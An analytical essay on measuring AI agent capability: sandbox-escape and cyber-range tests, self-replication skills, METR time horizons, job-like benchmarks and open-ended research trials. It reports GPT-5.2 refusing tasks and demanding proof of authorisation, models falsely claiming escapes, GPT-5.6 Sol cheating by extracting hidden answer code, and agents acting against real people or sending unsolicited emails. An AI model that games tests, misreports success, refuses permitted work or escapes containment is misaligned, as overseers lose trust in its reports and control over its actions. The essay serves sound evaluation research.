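Some models scored badly at least partly because they stopped trying. GPT-5.2 refused 4 of the 18 tasks at the start, and in about 46% of its attempts it wrote something that looked like a refusal, often a request for proof of authorisation. Models sometimes succeeded after a refusal. But GPT-5.2 stopped before its tokens ran out in 92% of its failures, GPT-OSS-120B in 80% and GPT-5-mini in 67%. Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 never stopped early.

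This makes GPT-5.2's overall score of 27% hard to interpret. The older GPT-5 scored 50%, and Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened GPT-5.2's skills as an agent. It seems at least as plausible that GPT-5.2 refuses or gives up more often. Haiku 4.5's score of 18% is better evidence of low ability because the model kept trying. A failed escape is weak evidence that a model can't do open-ended work unless we know whether the model lacked the ability or stopped trying.

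Models also differed in how often they falsely claimed to have escaped. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 87% of its failures, GPT-OSS-120B in 67% and GPT-5.2 in 31%. DeepSeek-R1 submitted an average of 21 wrong answers per attempt, and 94 in one case. GPT-5, Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no false claims. Some of the percentages are based on fewer than 20 attempts, because Claude Opus 4.6, which classified some of this behaviour for the researchers, read only one log for each model and task.

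False claims had no effect on the escape scores because a program compared each answer with the correct string. They would matter much more in a research project, where an unfounded claim of success can look like a finding and someone has to take time to check it.

### Attacks on whole networks

Most successful escapes in the first tests took fewer than 25 messages, although more than 10% of Opus 4.5's and GPT-5.2's took over 100. AISI's cyber ranges require more sustained work. In each range, the agent has to get past a series of obstacles in a simulated computer network to reach a target. One range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company in 32 steps, which a human expert would need an estimated 20 hours to complete.

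In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that by May it succeeded in 6 of 10, while GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence of improvement. If the true success rate had stayed at around 45%, a difference at least that large would still occur about a quarter of the time.

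The result is more impressive as evidence that the agent could keep going. If every step had the same independent chance of success, an agent would need to succeed at each step about 98% of the time to finish all 32 in 60% of its attempts. That figure allows for retries within a step, so the agent may have made many mistakes, but it rarely made one that it couldn't get past. But the number of steps is no better a measure of difficulty than expert time. Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system, in only 3 of 10 attempts.

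These early ranges were also easier than a real company network in important ways. The agent started with access to the network, and AISI notes that the ranges had no active defenders, defensive tools or penalty for setting off alerts. The Last Ones, like SandboxEscapeBench, had a planted route to its target.

AISI removed the planted route from its hardest range, Zero Energy, and gave it much stronger security. It spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two such models had solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

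The Astra models worked alone, with no guidance beyond an objective. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. AISI reports that the agents formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which no model had done in AISI's earlier ranges.

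This makes it harder to dismiss success at breaking into systems as recall of published weaknesses. The agents reliably did some of a researcher's work for longer than a working day. But their goal was narrow, and a program could have checked whether they had reached it. Nobody had to judge whether they had chosen a worthwhile question or drawn sound conclusions. Zero Energy is therefore strong evidence that a model can do long work with a precise goal, but much weaker evidence that it can do long work with a vague one.

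AISI qualifies the result in several ways. It disabled the models' cyber safeguards. Automated protection was running on the simulated computers, but no person or AI was responding to alerts, and AISI switched off one security feature because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations use. A set-up error gave the agents more access at the start than AISI intended, though no login details. Mathur writes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI plans to test two starting positions in the next version, one outside the network and one inside.

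The agents in Zero Energy had no internet access. AISI had become more cautious about granting it after agents in an earlier cyber test acted against real people. It paused its riskiest tests, then resumed most of its evaluation work with tighter internet controls and live monitoring (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

A model with a perfect score on one simulated network can still fail often against real products. Irregular, a company that tests the security capabilities of AI models, set GPT-6 Astra challenges on real software and hardware. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top "elite" category. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 14%, 15%, 17% and zero. On a separate set of scenarios, which test whether a model can plan a whole attack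 and recover from setbacks, the average success rate rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. Like AISI's results, both sets show a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The component skills of self-replication

AISI also tests some of the skills a model would need to copy itself to other machines, and in April 2025 it published RepliBench, a benchmark for these skills. Success rates on AISI's self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. AISI cautions that success in simplified tests does not mean that a model could replicate itself in real conditions.

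A model could also score well on individual skills and still be unlikely to complete the full sequence. If it succeeded at each of five independent skills 60% of the time, it would complete all five only about 8% of the time, though retries or closely related skills would improve its chances.

### What a planted weakness and a stated goal leave untested

The chance of an escape during an ordinary run of an agent is the product of three probabilities:

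P(escape) = P(the sandbox has a usable weakness) × P(the agent tries to get out, given the weakness) × P(it succeeds, given both)

SandboxEscapeBench plants a weakness in the sandbox and tells the agent to escape, which makes an attempt almost certain. It therefore measures the probability that an attempt succeeds when a usable weakness exists. If one sandbox in 20 had such a weakness and an agent tried to escape in one run out of 1,000, Mythos Preview's success rate of 84% would produce only about one escape in 24,000 runs, but that would still be about 42 escapes in a million runs. The one-in-20 and one-in-1,000 figures are invented for illustration, and a tenfold error in either would change the result tenfold.

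The first probability depends on who built the sandbox. Marchand and colleagues note that the easiest tasks copy mistakes developers make in tools and hastily built test systems. Large AI providers typically use stronger isolation than ordinary containers. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends that organisations, at a minimum, run the container inside a virtual machine. SandboxEscapeBench has no tasks that put the agent in a correctly configured container with no known weakness, so its scores don't measure how often a model would escape from one.

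Tasks in which escape is impossible would also test whether an agent stops when it should. Every sandbox in the benchmark has a way out, so an agent never loses by continuing until its tokens run out. In a sound sandbox, the same persistence would waste money and might break something. People who do open-ended work often have to decide that a line of enquiry is hopeless, and a test in which every problem has a solution can't measure how well an agent makes that decision.

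In SandboxEscapeBench, the researchers tell the agent to escape, which removes another judgement. An agent that escapes without instructions has to notice, in the middle of some other task, that the sandbox is in its way, and then decide that getting out is worth the effort and risk. The attempt also ends once the agent has read one file on the host, so it doesn't have to find a use for its new access, avoid discovery or keep working towards anything else.

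## Timed task suites and job-like benchmarks

The escape tests showed that expert time is a poor guide to whether a model can do a particular task. METR's time horizon also uses human time as its scale, but it averages over more than 200 tasks, so a few misleading ones matter less. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR rejects the common reading of the horizon as the length of time an agent can work alone, because agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Benchmarks built from paid jobs give much lower scores, partly because they include things METR's tasks leave out.

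### How METR calculates a time horizon

Time Horizon 1.1, the version of the suite that METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained and has a clear success criterion that a program can check.

METR first measures how long each task takes people. It hires professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agent, and asks them to work quickly. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful participants' times, which one very slow time raises less than it would an ordinary average. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task.

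METR then runs the agent six times on each task, with limits on tokens and time. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated, and METR rescores them. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the odds of success as

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds and t is the time the task takes a person. METR estimates h and β separately for each model by fitting the curve to that model's results. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that the curve depends on the logarithm of human time, so going from 10 minutes to 20 lowers the odds by the same factor as going from 10 hours to 20.

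An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is h × 4^(−1/β). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam reads Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon from METR's chart as four hours. Its 50% horizon is at least 16 hours. If it is exactly 16, β is 1, and the model's odds of success on any task are 16 divided by the task's length in hours. That would give it an 89% chance on a two-hour task and a 33% chance on a 32-hour one. Its 95% horizon would be about 50 minutes and its 99% horizon about 10 minutes, although METR doesn't publish horizons at those levels.

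Repeated runs on the same task tend to have the same outcome, so a 50% horizon does not mean that a model has a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. Among tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew which tasks GPT-5 always completes could rely on it for those far more than the 50% figure suggests, but this is often hard to know in advance.

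The human times are for people new to the project, as METR's contractors are, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time. A long task must also be a single piece of work. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could split them up. Repairs to a complex system are harder to split up because each one may reveal the next problem.

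### From GPT-5 to Claude Mythos Preview

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake, lowering recent models' values by up to 20%. The table therefore mixes older and corrected figures. The first two rows come from METR (2026), the Opus 4.6 figures from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the Mythos Preview figures from The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

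| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | March correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 h | 5 to 66 h | After |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h | After |

The increase is large even if we take 20% off the first two values. Its exact size is much less certain, because the intervals for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview overlap almost completely. METR calls any measurement with this suite above 16 hours unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. Thirty-one take at least eight hours, and METR timed people on only five of those.

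Tasks that a model nearly always completes do little to locate its 50% point. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post from April 2026, gives the example of Opus 4.6, which had a 98% success rate on the 82 tasks that take people under four minutes. More than a third of the suite therefore contributes almost nothing to the estimate for such a strong model. The post's proposed remedy is to add more long tasks.

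A METR researcher replied that the intervals come largely from uncertainty about the task suite, so the differences between models are generally significant. For example, if the suite happened to be too easy, every model's horizon would be overestimated, but the ranking might hardly change. The researcher agreed that the shortage of long tasks was a "real problem". METR and Epoch AI had built MirrorCode, a suite of long programming tasks, but models partly mastered it during its development, and its tasks were less representative than METR's existing ones.

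According to another reply to the post, most jobs that take a person more than 16 hours are not self-contained, so a suite of self-contained tasks becomes less representative as the tasks get longer. Money would not solve this problem. The people being timed also have to be skilled enough to finish the tasks.

The choice of tasks has substantially changed some results. METR first estimated 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, using an older suite of 170 tasks. The January revision raised that estimate by 55% and lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, although the models hadn't changed. METR attributes such changes mainly to the different tasks and to random variation between runs. Its estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also comes from the older suite, so its being lower than GPT-5's revised estimate doesn't show that the model was worse.

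The human times are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts lengthened horizons by 28% to 47%. People who fail probably would have needed longer, so leaving them out makes tasks look too short. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, putting a 16-hour horizon between 7 and 37 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. We can therefore trust the growth rate more than the number of hours, although ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used stronger people for harder tasks.

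### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same kind of harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR usually marks such attempts as failures, but the model's result depended greatly on whether they were scored that way.

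| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

With cheating counted as failure, GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. If cheating counted as success, it could do tasks that would take a person nearly seven working weeks. The highest estimate of the task length it could handle is about 24 times the lowest.

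Each way of scoring the cheating attempts has a flaw. Counting them as failures can understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to do the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes measures whether the model can get the scoring program to accept its answer, which may have little to do with the intended work. Excluding them removed all the data for several long tasks that mattered most to the estimate. METR considered none of the three resulting values robust. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones.

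A model that readily exploits its environment is probably more likely to escape a sandbox, but under METR's standard rule the same habit lowers its time horizon. Part of any difference between a model's escape score and its horizon could therefore come from how the testers scored it. METR also thinks the wording of instructions can affect how often models cheat, so it would be wrong to treat GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating rate as fixed.

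### Reliability and judgement

Gary Marcus's main objection to the Mythos Preview result, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, was that 50% success is a low bar and does not address reliability at all. He also disputed that Mythos Preview had "broken" the chart, because there was still plenty of room for improvement on the same tasks at 80% or 95% success.

He is right about the room for improvement. The four-hour figure at 80% also falls in a range where METR has more tasks, so it is probably a better measurement than the headline figure and more useful for deciding what to delegate. The difference was already large for GPT-5, whose 80% horizon on METR's original suite was 25 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes at 50%, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*.

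METR responds to the demand for a 99% horizon by saying that one would be hard to measure, because it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. METR expects horizons at high reliability to follow a similar trend because the trends at 50% and 80% are similar. This expectation is about how fast reliability is improving, so it doesn't help someone who needs 99% reliability now.

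Marcus also objected that the chart covers only software development, that its tasks take a day or two at most while engineers oversee projects for months, and that much of the recent progress might come from the harness, meaning the tools around the model. METR largely agrees about the range of tasks. It compared its own harness with the commercial programs Claude Code and Codex and found no significant difference. This makes it less likely that a better harness explains the trend, but all three harnesses let a model run code and read the result, so the comparison can't show how much that ability contributes.

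METR had itself examined the narrow range of tasks in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025), which applied a version of the method that needs less detailed data to other work, including self-driving and computer use. Horizons grew exponentially in other domains too. The large gap for visual computer use dates from this period, and models have since improved a great deal, so the old ratio is not a reliable guide to a 2026 horizon.

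Even within software, automatic tests miss some of what matters. An earlier METR study found that agents' success fell substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on such tests. Later research used SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents repair real open-source software and hidden tests check the repair. Human maintainers rejected half of the changes that had passed, because of poor code quality or broken project conventions, according to a summary of METR's research, *AI time horizons double every seven months, METR study shows* (2026).

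The finding shows that a horizon can shrink enormously when the standard changes from passing tests to producing work that somebody will use. If maintainers rejected half of the passing work at every task length, no agent could have a 50% horizon, since even a perfect test score would mean 50% acceptance. That is too harsh as a general conclusion, because maintainers also reject changes written by people, and an agent could often fix a breach of convention if someone pointed it out.

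METR has begun to test judgement more directly. In September 2026, it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a contest to speed up the training of a small language model and a set of conceptual arguments (METR, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, contains METR's newest evidence on public models. The update added much longer tasks and some that were more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report.

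Progress was still exponential on tasks that a program can check, but results were weaker on tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On evaluation design, METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Apparently a design can just clear METR's bar and still not be one its researchers would use.

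These results favour the view that progress on open-ended work lags behind progress on checkable tasks, but they don't show that it has stalled. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish, which is a reason to be cautious about any estimate of how long the lag is.

### The same scale on real research tasks

AI developers can study the tasks their own staff give to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents completed research tasks without human help in 2026.

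| Estimated human time | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These tasks come from actual research, but many are fairly well specified. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents still had trouble with research judgement, planning experiments and software quality. Work that looked finished sometimes contained mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct.

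We can use METR's formula to roughly convert OpenAI's success rates into horizons. If we assume the two groups of tasks take about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale, the 50% horizon rises from around 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October. It would have doubled about every five months, close to the four months that recent readings of METR's chart suggest. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes.

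If that is correct, OpenAI's agents became much more likely to succeed at long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones. That would support Marcus and count against METR's expectation that the trends are similar. The evidence is thin, because each curve is based on two points and the 80% figures are for much shorter tasks than those in the data. Naam, who used more of OpenAI's data, also found that the 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied.

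Naam estimates that the 80% horizon on real work is about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible assignments and faulty tools, and about nine minutes for Google. He calculates that estimates based on METR's chart, using projections for newer models, are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The four hours he reads from the chart for Mythos Preview is about 15 times the OpenAI figure and 27 times the Google figure.

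Some of this gap arises because the task times are based on people who work at different speeds. Naam notes that an expert in the relevant field might do one of METR's tasks up to ten times faster than a generally skilled programmer. A job that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes might then take METR's contractor 2 hours 40 minutes, which would shrink the 15-fold gap to 1.5-fold. The full factor of ten probably doesn't apply to every task, and OpenAI's October agents ought to have been better than Mythos Preview was in March, so a real gap seems likely to remain, though it could be much smaller than Naam's ratios.

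The success rate also depends on which tasks staff give to agents. Researchers may give them the easiest work, which raises the rate, or try them on harder and vaguer jobs as they improve, which lowers it. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI says its models do less well on tasks from employees than on METR's tasks, which are easier to do and to check. A time horizon is therefore a proxy for real work, much as an escape would be, although the time horizon covers far more tasks.

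### Benchmarks built from whole jobs

Another approach is to give agents complete pieces of work and judge whether the result would be acceptable. These tests measure the ability people care about (construct validity), but grading them is slower and more open to disagreement.

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025, tests agents on 240 projects that clients had already paid freelancers to complete, in fields such as design, video, architecture and game development. The median project had taken the freelancer about 11.5 hours. Human graders compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. At launch, the best agent, Manus, met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Agents failed mostly because their work was poor or incomplete, and some of the files they delivered were corrupt or empty.

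A score that low is hard to reconcile with GPT-5's horizon of several hours unless performance depends heavily on the kind of work. Many of the projects involve images, sound or three-dimensional models, which an agent can't check as easily as code. The launch tests are also more than a year old, and of the models in METR's series above, only GPT-5 was available at the time. The 2.5% is evidence of how large the gap was in 2025, but it isn't a sound estimate for agents at the end of 2026.

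OSWorld 2.0 focuses on a different part of office work, the use of a computer and its programs. At its release in June 2026, the full-completion rate was 20.6%. This rate is a better comparison with sandbox escape than a partial-credit score, because an escape also either happens or doesn't. An agent that gets nine steps out of ten right earns most of the partial credit but may still leave the job undone. Partial credit is more useful for forecasting, since it can show improvement before agents finish many whole tasks.

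*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, November 2026) introduced a benchmark that covers 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance, biology and cybersecurity, and on which the best model scored 12%. Kan, Megalaa and Patel, who work for the research firm SemiAnalysis, chose fields in which they expect advanced AI to earn the most money and left out others, such as insurance and government, so the score doesn't represent the economy as a whole. The result shows that current models can still do badly on a test of difficult professional work, months after they became too capable for METR's older suite.

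The grader can change what a job-like benchmark measures. OpenAI designed GDPval, a set of long professional tasks, for expert reviewers to grade by hand. Kapoor and colleagues point out that people commonly report results from GDPval-AA, a version graded by a language model. Model grading is much cheaper, but if the grader gives high scores to answers that merely look professional, the tested model can improve its score without doing work an expert would accept.

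Low scores on such benchmarks can also understate agents' abilities. Kapoor and colleagues give examples of agents that encounter a CAPTCHA, hit a rate limit, or get stuck on a badly designed button. A person could remove these obstacles in seconds, and an employer who wanted the work done probably would. Benchmarks also tend to have small budgets because testers must pay for hundreds of runs. An agent that fails with a few dollars' worth of computing might succeed with a thousand dollars' worth.

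We should discount failures caused by these obstacles, such as login pages, if we want to know whether an agent can do a job with occasional help, but count them if we want to know whether it can work without supervision, because dealing with unexpected obstacles is part of the job.

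## Trials on real, open-ended work

In an open-world evaluation, unlike a benchmark, people may remove obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, as long as they record each intervention. Researchers and companies have run such trials on publishing an app, managing a shop, writing large programs and doing AI research.

### Why run a task only once

Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmark scores can be too high because test questions have leaked into the training data, or too low because of small budgets or incidental obstacles. A single trial can allow a much larger budget and more help with obstacles, since its purpose is to find the best an agent can do.

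A best-case result doesn't show how reliable the agent is. An agent may complete a job in only one trial out of ten, and people will probably hear about that trial. Kapoor and colleagues accept that single trials can't rank models, because results may vary more between runs of one agent than between two agents. They recommend that researchers also report pass@k or success per dollar where they can afford to.

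These trials also rely more on the researchers' judgement than benchmarks do. They have to decide which obstacles were the agent's own fault, and they can easily miss something important in logs that can run to hundreds of millions of tokens. Repeating a trial a year later may not help, because by then the agent can find more information online.

### Publishing an app

In the iPhone app trial, Kapoor and colleagues gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 a virtual Mac with broad permissions, plus accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. The agent ran in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. Setup took about eight hours of human work and $50. The researchers told the agent that they were evaluating it and would judge it on avoidable requests for help.

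In about 45 minutes, the agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, filled in Apple's forms and submitted the app. Apple approved it ten days later. People intervened five times. Four of those interventions had little to do with the agent's ability, since Apple requires a person for some steps, such as approving a two-factor login and releasing the app, and the harness crashed once. In the other, the agent couldn't find login details that the researchers had already given it, so it asked for help. After a prompt, it found a stored key that let it continue.

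Kapoor and colleagues attribute this to memory management rather than a gap in capability, since the agent could log in once it knew where to look. That seems too generous if the question is whether an agent can do long work alone, because keeping track of what it has been given is a large part of a long job.

The job also involved less than ten days of work. After the first 45 minutes, the agent mostly checked whether Apple had replied, which accounted for about $975 of the $1,000 total. The researchers were partly responsible for this expense because they had set the harness to check every 5 minutes instead of every 30. Partway through, without being asked, the agent handed the checks to subagents (helper agents it starts itself) and began keeping shorter notes. This cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

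The submission included a picture with obvious formatting errors, as well as the invented phone number and the sound switch that did nothing. Apple raised no serious objection to any of it, so the trial didn't show how the agent would respond to a rejection. The result is good evidence that in early 2026 an agent could get a simple app through a bureaucratic process with very little help. The researchers warned Apple four weeks before they published, because a spammer could use one such set-up for any number of apps.

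### Answering an open research question

The same group then tested agents on a much vaguer task. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account of the two research trials described in the AI as Normal Technology essay. In what they call a shadow evaluation, an agent works on the research question from an unpublished paper, so it can't look up the findings. That paper's authors, who have already spent months on the question, grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission.

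The two research questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The first was whether researchers can separate, measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The second was how to build a detector that warns when a model that works with tables of data becomes less accurate because the data have changed. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw and had $3,000 for model use, additional computing credit, and six days, including a 24-hour extension.

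The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People intervened to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline and ask for more readable drafts. The agents did better than the researchers' collaborators had expected. Of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this before the trial, 9 thought the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors.

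The authors still rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. Both agents had started with hypotheses much like the authors' own early ideas, but dropped them after weak tests on small, hand-picked or artificial data. The agent working on personality traits had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The agent working on the detector rejected six approaches within 14 hours and didn't try another in the remaining 100 or so hours. It wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called that inference "a huge leap".

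A subagent that saw only the finished drafts reviewed them over fifteen rounds and never recommended acceptance. It found many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to start again with a better design. So the model could apparently recognise weak research when asked to review it, but it didn't change course as a result. Kirgis and colleagues caution that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

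To check whether the harness or the model caused the problems, the researchers repeated the detector trial with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. This agent found a dataset with real changes in it, whereas the first had relied mostly on artificial ones, but it otherwise made many of the same mistakes. The Opus agents had left more than half of their budgets unspent, while this one spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and had little left for larger experiments or writing.

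Overspending and underspending both seem to come from bad planning, which suggests that a tendency to stop early isn't the whole explanation. But the Codex set-up restarted the agent whenever it stopped with time and money left, so GPT-5.6 Sol may also have had a tendency to stop early that the restarts hid.

These trials have clear weaknesses. They cover two questions, the graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and the graders may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some members of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement by AI is imminent. They have released the reviews and much of the underlying material so that others can check their interpretation.

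The standard of comparison is also a problem, because the original papers took far longer than six days and far more computing. Many good researchers would fail to produce a NeurIPS paper in six days. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents left resources unused and that the graders objected to the choice of experiments, not the number. This reply is convincing about money but less so about time, since the agents used nearly all of the six days. We can most safely conclude that the agents made poor decisions with the time they had. It is still unknown whether a person would have done better in a week.

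Some AI-written papers have passed blind peer review, including one at a workshop and one at a major language-research conference in 2025. Kirgis and colleagues are sceptical of this test because a developer can generate many papers cheaply and report only the acceptances. In the terms used for escapes, an accepted paper is a pass@k result with an unknown k. Peer review is also noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

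### Research with a clear signal

Before its release, Claude Mythos Preview did much better on a different unpublished research task. Anthropic describes the test under external testing in the model's system card, its published report on the model's abilities and risks, but doesn't name the group that ran it. Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights behind the task, while Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. The testers estimated that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to think of, test and implement those four.

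Their criticisms were much like those the graders made of the two rejected papers. Mythos Preview judged the quality of its own ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. These weaknesses, together with a tight time limit, prevented it from finding the fifth insight and completing the task.

Similar faults did less damage here, most likely because the task had a clear goal and gave fairly quick feedback on whether an idea worked. The testers thought these features might make it especially suitable for automation. An agent with poor judgement can do well under those conditions by trying things and keeping what works.

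The choice of model may also have affected the results. According to Anthropic (2026), Opus 4.8 does not advance the capability frontier beyond Mythos Preview, so a stronger model might have done better on the two NeurIPS questions. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research.

Agents have improved fastest at research where the right answer is already known. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which an agent receives the data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had mastered the benchmark fifteen months later.

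### A shop, a village and a million lines of code

Kapoor and colleagues also surveyed ten trials that other groups ran between February 2025 and March 2026. The table lists five of them. In most cases, the only account comes from the people who ran the trial.

| Trial | What the agents achieved | Where they fell short | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, a small shop (Anthropic and Andon Labs) | Weekly profit in the second phase | Losses in the first phase; people tricked the agent into giving away stock | Monitoring |
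| AI Village, several agents with shared goals (AI Digest) | Built word games and launched a newsletter | Invented facts, unproductive loops, trouble with ordinary computer screens | Set-up only |
| C compiler (Anthropic) | Passed 99% of a demanding test suite and compiled the Linux kernel | Slow compiled programs; past about 100,000 lines of code, repairs broke other features | Monitoring |
| Web browser (Cursor) | Over a million lines of code in a week; displayed simple websites | Far from production quality | Set-up only |
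| vinext, a new version of the web framework Next.js (Cloudflare) | Covered 94% of the framework's functions for about $1,100 | Security limitations | An engineer worked with the agent |

The agents working on the compiler and vinext could keep running existing tests to find out what was still wrong. An agent running a shop can measure its profit, but profit is a slow and confusing signal that doesn't show which of last week's decisions was the mistake. In the first phase of Project Vend, the agent planned badly, invented facts and gave excessive discounts.

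The second phase used newer models and went better, but Wall Street Journal staff who were testing the agent then persuaded it to give stock away. An agent can't run a shop alone until it can deal with dishonest customers. Andon Labs has since begun a harder trial, in which an agent called Luna has a three-year lease on a real shop and has to hire employees.

The AI Village probably has the loosest goals of the five, such as raising money for charity or organising an event. Its agents have improved recently, and models from late 2025 could keep working on a goal for several weeks. But its agents once tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails.

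The trials differ both in how precise the goal was and in how much help the agents had, which makes it harder to establish from the table that agents do well when the goal is precise and badly when it isn't. Vinext had one of the most precise goals and also the most human help. The browser is an exception because its goal was fairly precise and people only set it up. It worked, though Cursor's agents had first tried to organise themselves as equals, and only two or three of them were effective until a hierarchy replaced that arrangement. Some of these trials also began with models that were already old when Mythos Preview appeared, so their failures are weak evidence of what agents could do in late 2026.

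### What the laboratories record about their own work

AI companies have much more evidence than outside researchers, because their staff give agents real work every day. The companies also grade that work themselves. According to OpenAI, by mid-August 2026 agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. In September the company announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

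OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks its researchers gave them. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Counting those tasks as successes therefore gives a success rate more than twice the rate for agents working alone.

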